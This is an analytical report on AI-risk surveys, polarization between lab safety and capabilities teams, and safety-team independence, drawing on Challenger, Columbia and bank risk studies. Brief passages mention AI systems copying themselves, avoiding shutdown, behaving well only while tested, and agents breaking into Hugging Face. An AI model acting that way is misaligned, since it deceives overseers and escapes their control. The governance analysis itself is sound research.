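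### Why the numbers are hard to trust

Survey results depend heavily on who chooses to respond. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered a lightly reworded version of the AI Impacts question. The median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the median for machine learning researchers. The change in wording and the two-year gap between the surveys may explain some of the difference, but most of it is probably because people who are afraid of AI are more likely to attend an event about its existential risk.

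AI Impacts took more care than anyone else to limit self-selection. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of the people who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Respondents who had barely thought about the subject, and so had little reason to volunteer out of fear, gave the same 5% median as everyone else. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a well-known machine learning researcher, declined to take part because he thought the questions took an "AI-doomer" point of view. Still, it would take a great many sceptics like him to bring the median down to 1%. Bensinger's respondents, by contrast, knew what the survey was about, and many knew that he thought the risk was high.

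People who give these estimates may also have different events in mind. Some of Bensinger's respondents pointed out that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been might still be wonderful. One answered 50% to Bensinger's second question but added that on the most plausible narrow reading the answer was more like 15%. AI Impacts concedes that its respondents may have had something other than literal extinction in mind. People also use "p(doom)" both for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe and for the chance that it does so if somebody builds AGI. An engineer who thinks there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2050, and a 20% chance that AGI ends in disaster, can honestly answer 12% or 20%, depending on which meaning they use.

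People who aren't used to tiny probabilities may also be bad at expressing them. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, gave answers almost a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that AI researchers would be so easily swayed, and it's hard to see how someone who meant one in a million would type 5%. But a change of format can shift answers by much more than the difference between 5% and 10%.

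Employees have further reasons to be careful. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that at a New York City Council hearing in October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was, while former insiders testified that it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI. The former insiders may have left because they were more worried, or they may have been free to give a number. Coxon's post, which is one person's account of other people's conversations, gives some support to the second explanation. It accuses executives and senior researchers of softening their language for the press and expressing fear in private.

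The pressure can also push estimates up. A safety researcher who tells colleagues that the risk is 1% may have to explain why the team needs more staff. Promising anonymity removes only some of this pressure, because an answer marked "alignment researcher, joined in 2023, Google DeepMind" could belong to only a few people.

### How an average moves when nobody changes their mind

Even if every employee answers honestly, a team's average estimate can mislead people who treat it as a measure of how the team changes its members' views. People who fear AI tend to choose safety jobs. Suppose a lab hires 100 people, of whom 20 put the risk of catastrophe at 40% and 80 put it at 10%. If half of the first group and one in eight of the second join the safety team, that team's average estimate will be 25%, compared with about 14% among the other recruits, before the work has changed anyone's mind.

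The safety team now has 20 members. Ten estimate the risk at 40% and ten at 10%, so their mean estimate is 25%. The 80 people in other jobs average about 14%. The gap between the two groups is 11 points before anyone has attended a meeting.

Two years later, seven of the worried safety researchers resign. Of the 13 who remain, three estimate the risk at 40% and ten at 10%, so the team's mean is now about 17%. The gap with everyone else has shrunk from 11 points to three. An executive could truthfully announce that the safety team has become much less worried and that the company's teams now largely agree, though no one has changed their estimate.

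| | Safety team's mean | Everyone else's mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| After hiring | 25% | 14% | 11 points |
| After seven resignations | 17% | 14% | 3 points |

Transfers can make the comparison even more confusing, because they can lower both groups' averages without anyone changing their estimate. This happens, for example, when an engineer who estimates the risk at 20% moves from a group that averages 14% to one that averages 25%.

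After the Superalignment resignations of 2024, a survey of OpenAI's remaining safety staff might have found them calmer than a survey the previous summer, simply because of who had left. A large gap between the two groups at any one moment also doesn't prove that working on safety makes people gloomy or that working on capabilities makes them complacent.

### A survey that would answer the question

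A study could avoid this problem by following people instead of teams. An outside body, such as a university, would ask everyone who accepts a job at one of several frontier labs for a risk estimate before they start, again a year later, and after any change of team. It would also keep asking those who leave, because otherwise resignations would distort the result as they do in the example. The sample would have to include capabilities and product staff from the beginning, since almost nobody has surveyed them.

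The Forecasting Research Institute already does something similar with a panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes how the institute repeated a question about AI's effect on society that it had first asked in the summer of 2025. In a later round, presented in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than 10% of the world's population. That is a much better question than "what is your p(doom)?", because people who give different answers at least disagree about the same event. A survey of lab staff could use the same question with a fixed date, and add a separate question about permanent loss of human control.

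The survey should also ask how long a delay each person would accept to halve the risk, since that is closer to what teams argue about before a launch. Each group could guess the other's median estimate. If the capabilities staff's median is 8% and safety staff believe it is 1%, some of the hostility comes from a mistake that sharing the results could correct.

The main statistical problem is that the teams are small. Answers to the first AI Impacts question had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. If lab staff vary that much, a single comparison of 30 safety staff with 30 capabilities staff could reliably detect only a gap of about 17 points or more. Asking the same people repeatedly reduces the noise, because each person's first answer serves as a baseline for later ones. Several labs would still have to take part, and the organisers would have to pool the results before publishing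 them, partly so that no manager could work out who said what.

If, for example, new safety staff estimate the risk at 25% both when they arrive and a year later, while capabilities staff stay at 14%, the gap comes from who takes which job. If both groups start at 15% and drift apart, something about the work is changing their minds, whether it's the evidence they see, their incentives or discussions with like-minded colleagues.

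People who change teams can help show whether a team affects its members' estimates of the risk, but their moves can be hard to interpret. An engineer may ask for a transfer to safety because she has already started to worry, in which case the new team didn't cause her estimate to rise. Reorganisations are a better test because managers move whole groups of people whether or not they have changed their minds. OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since 2024. If somebody had asked them for an estimate before and after each reorganisation, there would already be fairly good evidence of whether changing teams changes people's estimates.

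## Does working in a separate safety team make views more extreme?

There are no before-and-after estimates from lab staff, so the best evidence comes from experiments on students, jurors and voters. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people who lean the same way on a question usually lean further that way after discussing it, an effect called group polarization. Teams of people who worry about AI and teams of people who don't both seem prone to it. But when researchers had worried and sceptical people discuss AI risk together for eight weeks, the gap between their views hardly closed, so a lack of opposing arguments probably wasn't the cause of their disagreement.

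### What happens when like-minded people talk

In 1961 James Stoner, a student at MIT's school of management, asked other graduate students to give advice in 12 imaginary dilemmas. In one, someone with a job for life gets an offer from a new company that might fail, and the students had to decide how likely the company must be to succeed before that person should accept. The students answered alone, then agreed on an answer as a group, then answered privately again.

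After discussion, 12 of Stoner's 13 groups accepted more risk than their typical member had beforehand, although most people at the time expected committees to be cautious. *The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) reports that 39% of private opinions also moved toward risk, while 16% moved toward caution and 45% didn't change. Later researchers found that some dilemmas made groups more cautious, such as whether to board a plane with severe abdominal pain. Groups moved in the direction their members already leaned, and those that started with more extreme views moved further.

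Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed in 1969 that group discussion can also make views more extreme on subjects other than risk. French students who mildly admired Charles de Gaulle admired him more after discussing him, and their mild dislike of Americans also grew. According to EBSCO, they found that polarization is likely when participants feel personally involved in the subject. Safety researchers probably feel this way about AI risk, since they have built careers around it.

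*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports the experiment that most resembles two separate teams. The researchers recruited 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, and put them into groups of about six, each from a single city, to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after. The Boulder groups became more liberal on all three subjects and the Colorado Springs groups became more conservative, so the two cities ended up further apart without hearing from each other. Because there were no mixed groups for comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the change came from having like-minded company. It also measured the effect of a single session, whereas colleagues talk for years.

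Probability estimates can polarize too. In an example from Chicago Booth's *Polarization*, a group rates, from zero to eight, how likely a product is to reach a sales target. A group with a median of six will usually settle on seven, and one with a median of three will usually settle on two.

How discussion changes a safety team's views presumably depends on what estimate its members treat as neutral. If we mechanically take the midpoint of the scale as neutral, a team whose median estimate of catastrophe is 20% leans toward low risk, so discussion ought to make it less worried. But if the members compare themselves with engineers who say 5%, then 20% leans toward alarm, and most of the arguments they know will be reasons for alarm.

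### Why it happens

One explanation for why like-minded groups become more extreme is that their members pool arguments. Someone who leans toward a view knows some of the reasons for it, and her colleagues know others. After they talk, each of them knows more reasons for the view but few new reasons against it.

The other main explanation is social comparison. People like to think they have a little more of some admired quality, such as boldness, than their peers. When they discover that their peers are just as bold, they take a more extreme position. A safety researcher who prides himself on taking extinction seriously may put its probability at 15%, then feel he has been complacent when he learns that the person at the next desk says 30%.

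Psychologists have argued for decades about whether group polarization comes more from hearing shared arguments or from social comparison. Showing people each other's positions, with no discussion, produces a shift about half as large as discussion does. That looks like social comparison, but people may also be treating a colleague's answer as evidence. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, a 1977 reply to critics, argued that shared arguments were enough to explain polarization and that it could occur without social comparison. Daniel Isenberg reviewed the research in 1986 and concluded that both processes operate, with arguments tending to have the larger effect. Textbooks such as Macmillan's *Group Decision Making* still teach both explanations.

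People can also talk themselves into a stronger opinion. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members spoke about an issue and how often they heard others speak about it. Repeating an opinion made the speaker's own view more extreme, especially in groups whose members borrowed each other's arguments. A safety researcher who explains to every new recruit why catastrophic risk is worrying may become more worried herself.

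Some positions are easier to argue for than others. In a study of mock juries, Sunstein and two colleagues found that discussion raised damages above the median juror's figure whenever that figure was more than zero. Most of the law students they asked agreed that it is easier to argue for a higher award than a lower one. Similarly, it may be awkward for someone in a safety team to argue for fewer precautions, or for someone in a product team to argue for a position that lets a rival launch first.

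### An example in odds

Sharing arguments within a team can move two teams' views further apart, even if nobody cares what their colleagues think of them. Suppose everyone at a lab starts with a 10% estimate of catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. Each safety researcher knows two arguments for worry, and each argument doubles the odds, bringing them to 4 to 9, or 31%. Different researchers know different arguments, and the team knows four in total. Once they have shared all four, every member has doubled the original odds four times, to 16 to 9, or 64%.

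Capabilities staff have four reassuring arguments, each of which halves the odds of catastrophe. An engineer who has heard two of them puts the odds at 1 to 36 (2.7%), and one who has heard all four puts them at 1 to 144 (0.7%).

| Arguments each person has heard | Safety staff | Capabilities staff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Two from their own side | 31% | 2.7% |
| All four from their own side | 64% | 0.7% |
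| All eight | 10% | 10% |

In the example, talking within teams widens the gap from 28 points to 63 because people treat the arguments they happen to hear as a fair sample of the arguments that exist, not because they are stubborn or dishonest. A safety researcher who remembered that her colleagues took their jobs because they worry about AI would expect to hear four good reasons for worry at lunch, whether or not the capabilities team had four equally good reasons for calm.

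The example's main assumption is that the arguments are independent, but real arguments overlap. "We can't test a model in every situation" and "a clever model might behave well only while we're testing it" are both reasons to distrust test results, so someone who already accepts one should change their view less on hearing the other. The right figure is 47% if one of the team's four arguments merely restates another, and 31% if the four are really two arguments in different words. In the second case, the team's lunch conversations have given its members no new reason to worry, but Brauer and colleagues' result suggests that they might become more worried anyway.

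The example also assumes that all eight arguments are equally sound. The mixed group returns to 10% only because the two sides cancel exactly. If the four reassuring arguments are worthless, the right answer is 64%, and the mixed group was wrong to let them lower its estimate to 10%.

Merging two teams doesn't guarantee balance either. Suppose a lab moves two safety researchers, who both know the same two arguments, into a larger engineering team that knows all four reassuring ones. Once everyone has shared their arguments, the engineers' risk estimate rises from 0.7% to 2.7%, while the researchers' falls from 31% to the same figure. The researchers end up close to the engineers' original view because the engineers brought more arguments.

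### Does hearing the other side help?

Amiram Vinokur and Eugene Burnstein assembled groups of six in which three people leaned strongly one way and three leaned strongly the other. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports massive movement toward the middle and only a little polarization in two experiments with 455 undergraduates.

People converged most on obscure facts, such as the population of the United States in 1900, and least on familiar controversies, such as capital punishment. Sunstein explains that people have usually heard most of the arguments about a familiar subject, so another discussion adds little. AI risk would be fairly obscure to most undergraduates, but for people at a frontier lab it is probably closer to a familiar controversy like capital punishment.

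Deliberative polling is a more elaborate attempt to give people both sides. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll in Dallas in September 2019. The organisers brought 526 registered American voters together for a long weekend and randomly assigned them to moderated groups of about 13. Experts with opposing views had checked the briefing papers, and participants could question panels of experts who disagreed. Participants rated 47 policy proposals before and after the weekend, as did a control group of 844 people who stayed at home.

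Republicans and Democrats started at opposite extremes on 26 of the proposals. Fishkin and colleagues report large movements away from those extremes and a large fall in hostility between the parties. Their definition of depolarization is generous, since it includes cases where both parties end up on the same side of an issue even if they are no closer together. Still, a weekend of political argument could easily have driven the parties further apart.

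Sunstein accepts that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarize. He thinks this is because the organisers supply arguments for both sides, whereas participants in ordinary experiments have only the arguments they bring. The voters in Fishkin's groups also gave their final answers confidentially and didn't have to agree on anything. A lab could copy most of this before a big launch by having both teams check the briefing, someone from neither team moderate, and everyone write down a private estimate before and after the discussion. The voters' freedom from consequences would be harder to copy, because lab staff may have promised customers a product by the end of the month.

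### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The closest thing to a direct test on AI risk is an adversarial collaboration that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The institute recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for events that would change their minds. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the typical worried participant 31.

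The project brought the two groups only slightly closer together. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* that the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. In odds, the worried group's median was about 330 times the sceptics' at the start and about 210 times at the end. Many participants didn't attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard.

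This is evidence against the idea that the two sides disagree because each has heard only its own arguments. By the end, each could summarise the other's case well, so they were roughly in the position of people who had heard all eight arguments in the odds example. The two sides still weighted the arguments very differently. The worried participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. The sceptics doubted that such arguments are much use for forecasting and tended to assume that the world changes slowly.

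Both the sceptics and the worried group gave around a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including outcomes short of extinction, were fairly similar, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics.

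Participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might narrow their disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics generally said that real demonstrations would sway them more than theory. The project took place three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the same people might disagree somewhat less now.

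Another informative question for both groups was whether their peers would change their minds. This could reflect social comparison or a sensible policy of learning from people they trust.

An earlier tournament gave a similar result. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that specialists and skilled generalist forecasters held discussions over four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side materially changed the other's views. People may not be unusually reluctant to change their minds about AI, however. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations reported that somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and about 41% in effect answered "it's complicated".

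Rosenberg and colleagues' participants are an imperfect stand-in for lab staff. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events, and the organisers chose both groups because they disagreed strongly. A graduate in her first month at a lab might change her mind much more easily. The participants' views may also have become more extreme within their own circles years earlier, and then become fixed. If so, separation helped create the disagreement, and eight weeks of contact was too little to undo it.

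### Would the same thing happen inside a lab?

A more extreme view can be the more accurate one. Virologists who spend years discussing pandemics with other virologists probably become more worried than the public, and few people would want to correct this by adding amateurs to the conversation. Sunstein notes that when a question has a factual answer, groups often move toward the member who knows it. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) links changes of opinion after discussion to people selectively adopting well-reasoned arguments, which is generally a desirable effect of discussion.

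So a safety team that moves from 20% to 40% hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but its members may feel surer than they should. Sunstein cites a study by Chip Heath and Richard Gonzalez in which talking to others made people more confident in their decisions without making the decisions better.

One reader of Rosenberg and colleagues' summary argued more harshly that if a long, complicated argument fails to persuade smart people chosen for their forecasting records, that is a very strong sign the argument isn't good enough. The reader added that safety researchers have more reason to be biased, because if they are right, they are among the most important people in history. This is a fair warning, but superforecasters earned their records on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. A lab could get better evidence by asking each team to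 predict next year's test results and security incidents. If the more worried team's predictions were consistently more accurate, its longer-range fears would deserve more weight.

Another objection is that lab staff aren't isolated from each other as the Colorado groups were. Safety staff review launches and ask for chips, so they regularly hear why other people disagree with them. This should weaken polarization, since Sunstein (2009) argues in *Going to Extremes* that separation from outsiders allows the process to continue undisturbed. If staff on both sides already know the main arguments, further talk within a team may not change their views much either. Any shift would then be most likely among the newest employees, who have heard fewer of those arguments.

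People are less likely to be persuaded by someone unfriendly, though, and the presence of a rival group makes polarization stronger. If a capabilities researcher calls a safety researcher a doomer the week before a launch, the remark mostly makes the safety researcher more aware of the division between their teams.

The way people communicate may also matter. In one experiment that Sunstein describes, students polarized most when they worked at computers in separate rooms and the researchers stressed their membership in a group. Employees who argue in a chat channel named after their team are in a slightly similar position, although they know who wrote each message.

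Safety and capabilities staff at a lab also share an employer, and many of them see the same unreleased models and own the same shares. This could pull the teams together, and the agreement between Coxon and Hubinger at Anthropic may be an example. But a sense of common fate tends to strengthen polarization, so the whole company could polarize as a group. The two teams might agree more each year about how close AGI is and how much it matters that their own lab builds it first, while both move away from the views of people outside the lab. Kokotajlo suspected something like this at OpenAI. A survey that compared only the two teams would find a small gap. To detect the shift, it would also have to question people who turned down a job at the lab.

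## Does a separate safety team protect unwelcome judgments?

Even if working apart makes a safety team's views somewhat more extreme, a lab might still want a separate team because its members can say things that product managers don't want to hear. Spaceflight and banking have much longer experience with separate teams than AI labs do. In both fields, a separate safety or risk team did little by itself. It seems to have helped more when its members had senior standing, or authority and money that the people they checked didn't control.

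### The arguments for and against independence

A tester's boss might run the product division and earn a bonus if a new model ships by September. If she finds in August that the model helps beginners with a dangerous experiment in 6 of 50 trials, she could write that it "gives meaningful help" or that it "gives no help in most trials". Both are true, and she may choose the milder sentence without being told to, because she knows who decides her pay, likes her colleagues, and isn't certain that the result matters. After a few years of such choices, the company's leaders could think the risk is much lower than any of the testers do.

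If a safety researcher worked for someone outside the product division, her pay would no longer depend on a launch. But she could still depend on executives for other resources. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, needed computing power from executives who had other uses for it.

The main argument against separation is that the tester would work further from the engineers and hear about problems later, when they are harder to fix. Leaders can also ignore a distant department more easily, and engineers who used to run an extra check may assume the safety team will do it.

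Independence can also make a safety team too cautious. People whose only job is safety will get the blame for a disaster but probably not for a pointless delay, so they have a reason to object too often. Managers may then learn to discount their objections.

Whether a separate safety team helps depends largely on why warnings fail. Independence should help if employees soften warnings under pressure, but another departmental boundary could make things worse if the right people never receive them.

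### Challenger and structural secrecy

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after rubber O-rings failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned NASA managers by teleconference about the cold weather. NASA had safety staff, but the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite them to the call, and that the team making key decisions during the countdown had no safety representative. After many hours of testimony, the commissioners realised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff.

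According to Psych Safety's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the launch for ten years and explained it as a "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually come to treat a warning sign as normal. NASA's engineers kept finding problems with the O-rings and applying fixes. Because the shuttle kept coming back, the fixes seemed to work and the risk came to look acceptable. Vaughan rejected the usual explanation that managers under pressure to launch had knowingly overruled the engineers. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* adds that the engineers who feared the cold didn't have enough data to persuade the managers.

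In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2015, first published in 1996), Vaughan devotes a chapter to "structural secrecy", the way an organisation's divisions can keep knowledge from the people who need it even when nobody means to hide anything. Each office understands its own part of the work, and reports lose detail as they move up, so a senior manager can read every report she receives and still not know what the engineers know. According to PSNet's 2005 summary of the book, secretive habits inside NASA's silos made this worse.

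Vaughan's study mostly supports the argument against separation. If managers honestly misjudged the danger because knowledge was scattered, protecting the safety staff's pay would not have been enough. But NASA didn't have a strong, independent safety office, so the accident can't show what one would have done.

AI labs could normalise deviance in much the same way, for example if they released ten models with mildly worrying test results and no disaster followed. But NASA's engineers could recover the boosters after a flight and look at the O-rings. A lab has no equally direct way to inspect a model's aims, and its next model may differ from the last far more than one shuttle flight differed from another.

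### Columbia and the independent technical authority

After the Challenger accident, the commission told NASA to create an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA opened a new headquarters office in July 1986, but its head had no direct authority, and safety work around the agency depended on other programmes and centres for money. In 1990 government auditors concluded that NASA still lacked an independent and effective safety organisation.

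On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had hit its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure were as much to blame as the foam.

While Columbia was in orbit, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the damage. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown it. The engineers gave a 40-minute briefing, but the managers in charge of the mission spent three minutes on it at their meeting. Safety staff were on the engineers' team and attended the managers' meetings, but they said little.

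The board blamed much of this silence on money. Shuttle managers "bought" safety services from NASA's centres, so they funded the jobs of the people who were supposed to check them. Safety staff also couldn't do detailed analysis of their own, so they had to either approve the programme's analysis or argue against people who almost always knew more. One official held four overlapping safety roles and was expected to give an independent assessment of his own work.

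The board also found that system safety engineering was cut off from mainstream engineering and too weak to influence the shuttle's design. NASA's safety staff therefore had the disadvantages of both arrangements. They depended on the programme for money but had little part in its technical work.

The board proposed an independent technical authority because it did not think a better-funded safety office would be enough. The authority's engineers would set the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

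Only this authority could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a standard. NASA had listed 4,222 possible component failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew, and had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than a third of those waivers had gone unreviewed for ten years. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

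The US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, one of the board's models, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The engineers who own its technical requirements are responsible for safety, not a separate oversight office. The programme's leaders also ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management has to do the critical examination itself.

Another model was the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks US Air Force rockets before launch. The board credited the corporation's work with helping to lower the failure rate to 2.9%, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches.

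This evidence is suggestive but fairly weak. The board chose organisations with good records and looked for common features, without checking how many less successful ones shared them. Air Force and commercial launches may also have differed in ways unrelated to independent checks. Independent reviewers can be wrong too. In 1996 NASA's outside safety panel judged that handing more of the shuttle's operations to a contractor had not created unacceptable risks, but that judgment didn't last. The board's agreement with Vaughan doesn't independently confirm her ideas, because she largely wrote one chapter of its report, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006).

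An AI lab would find the board's proposal hard to copy. Navy engineers can specify the pressure a pipe must withstand, but nobody knows how to write an equivalent requirement for a model's aims. A lab could more easily copy the rule about waivers. If a model crosses a danger threshold the week before launch, the people who want to launch it shouldn't be the ones to decide that the threshold was too strict.

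Many safety researchers at a lab also build the safeguards that other people must check. If these researchers became a purely independent authority, someone else would have to build the safeguards.

### Risk managers in banks

Banks provide enough cases for a statistical comparison. A trader can earn bonuses for years on a bet that occasionally loses a fortune, and a risk manager is supposed to stop her. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. They built a risk management index for each company for the years 1994 to 2009, using six measures:

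- whether it had a chief risk officer;
- whether that person was an executive officer;
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives;
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's;
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had financial experience;
- whether that committee met more often than the average one.

Ellul and Yerramilli compared this index with "tail risk", a company's average share-price loss on its worst 5% of trading days, or about 13 days a year. When they compared each company with itself over time, a rise of one standard deviation in the index went with a 13.2% fall in tail risk the following year. For a company with average tail risk, that would be a drop from 4.7% to about 4.1%. In a simpler comparison across companies, the fall was 5.4%. Companies with stronger risk management before the financial crisis also had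 fewer bad loans and lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008.

The main doubt is whether a powerful risk officer causes a bank to make safer bets, since a cautious bank may do both. Comparing the same bank at different times removes permanent differences in culture, but a recent scare may lead a bank to strengthen its risk management and make safer bets at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that such changes in caution couldn't explain the whole result, though they found the two explanations very hard to separate. They also found that the banks with the worst losses in the Russian crisis of 1998 didn't strengthen their risk management more than other banks afterwards, so a bad experience may not be enough to make a company do so.

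Four of the six measures concern whether a company had a risk officer, and that officer's rank and pay, so the study is better evidence about seniority than about separation. Having a risk officer was clearly not enough, since all of the companies had one by 2008, the year of the crash, up from about 40% in 1994.

A later study is even less encouraging about creating the post. After the crisis, a US law required banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) examined 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. It compared banks that had to change to comply with banks that already complied, and banks just above the size thresholds with banks just below them. It found no evidence that the committee or the officer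 reduced risk, and weak evidence that the officer increased it.

These two studies don't necessarily conflict. If a bank appoints a risk officer only because the law requires one, it can give that person a junior rank and ignore them. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite earlier research in which banks did better in 2007 and 2008 if their risk officer reported to the board.

Some evidence suggests that other staff take less care when a company appoints a risk officer. *The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) reports that banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives rose sharply after many of them appointed chief risk officers. The paper attributes this to "organizational licensing", in which trading-desk managers policed their own risks less once somebody else had the job. In a University of Toronto article, Pernell adds that the risk experts had started presenting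 themselves as able to increase profits, and promoted riskier behaviour as a result. Safety staff at a lab could also come to promote riskier behaviour if their managers mainly valued them for getting launches approved.

Differences between banks and AI labs limit what all these studies can show about labs. Banks have bad days every year, so researchers can measure whether those days become less bad, but they can't do this with AI catastrophes. Bank shareholders also have some reason to want a strong risk officer because they bear much of the loss from a bad bet, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the lab.

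### Four conditions, and a lab to try them on

Whether a separate safety team protects unwelcome judgments seems to depend on whom it reports to, who controls its budget, whether it can stop a release, and whether it sees the work early. The evidence about budget control is probably the strongest, since reviewers of NASA raised the same problem for more than a decade before the Columbia accident. The evidence for letting the team stop releases is weaker. In 2002, a task force proposed that an independent safety group hold one of "three keys" needed for a shuttle launch, but nobody had tried this, and the Columbia board called it an imperfect solution.

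Consider an invented lab called Pelham, with 1,200 employees and a safety team of 35.

| Condition | Arrangement at Pelham | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the team reports to | The chief executive, plus two private meetings a year with the board | Product managers can't rewrite its findings |
| Who controls its budget | The finance department pays salaries, but the head of research allots chips | It can speak freely but may lack the evidence to persuade anyone |
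| Whether it can stop a release | It can impose a 14-day delay, which the chief executive can end in writing | Someone senior has to deal with a warning |
| Whether it sees the work early | It receives the finished model ten days before launch | It finds problems when they are expensive to fix |

Pelham's safety team has too little time to test, even though it reports to the top and can delay a launch. Its biology tests take three weeks and it gets only ten days before launch, so it has to use its 14-day delay every time just to finish them. Product staff will soon see the delay as routine obstruction, and the chief executive will get used to ending it early.

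If the team instead received a nearly finished version eight weeks before launch, it could complete the tests with five weeks left for repairs. It would then need the delay only when something was wrong. This would burden Pelham very little, although the team would have to repeat some tests if the model changed in the meantime.

The team's access to chips is a harder problem. Suppose the head of research wants the chips for training the next model and offers the team a third of what it asked for. The tests would then take nine weeks instead of three, and the extra notice would no longer be enough. Pelham could avoid this by having its board decide once a year how many chips to reserve for testing, and by not letting the head of research reduce that number.

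A stronger veto might do harm at Pelham, because engineers could come to treat the safety team's approval as proof that a model is safe and stop looking for problems themselves. The company could reduce this danger by requiring the engineers to write the argument that a model is safe and having the safety team look for flaws in it.

### Three lines of defence and internal audit

Many banks and other large companies already divide responsibility in roughly this way. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) suggests that AI companies should too. The people who build a product form the first line and remain responsible for its risks. Specialists in the second line help them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors form the third line and tell the board whether the other two are doing their jobs. At Pelham, the engineers would be the first line and the safety team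 the second, but there is no third line.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model. But Schuett found no high-quality studies of whether it reduces risk. Critics say that spreading responsibility over several groups can leave nobody really in charge. They also warn that second-line staff may not realise they are seeing only what the first line chooses to show them, which is very close to Vaughan's structural secrecy.

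Schuett (2023) makes a fuller case for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. Internal auditors are employees who examine how well the company manages risk, but they report to the board and are organisationally independent of senior managers. At Pelham, an auditor might discover that the safety team had asked for chips four times and received them once, and could tell the board before the next launch. Whistleblowers could also take their concerns to the auditors. Schuett concedes that auditors would slow work down, that senior managers might capture them, and that they would be useful only if they were good enough to recognise bad practice.

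The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has made this question more pressing. Companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risk, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose who does the assessment.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three areas auditors could examine: the models themselves, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), and how leaders make decisions. Checks on models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Major releases come about every 110 days, so an auditor who checked models once a year would miss most of them. Decision-making changes more slowly, so auditors could review it less often.

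Gomez and colleagues favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. The head could see secrets that the company wouldn't show an outside firm, and the specialists would add expertise and credibility. In December 2025 they found little evidence that anyone was checking AI companies' governance this way yet. Most outside assurance covered particular models or ordinary information security.

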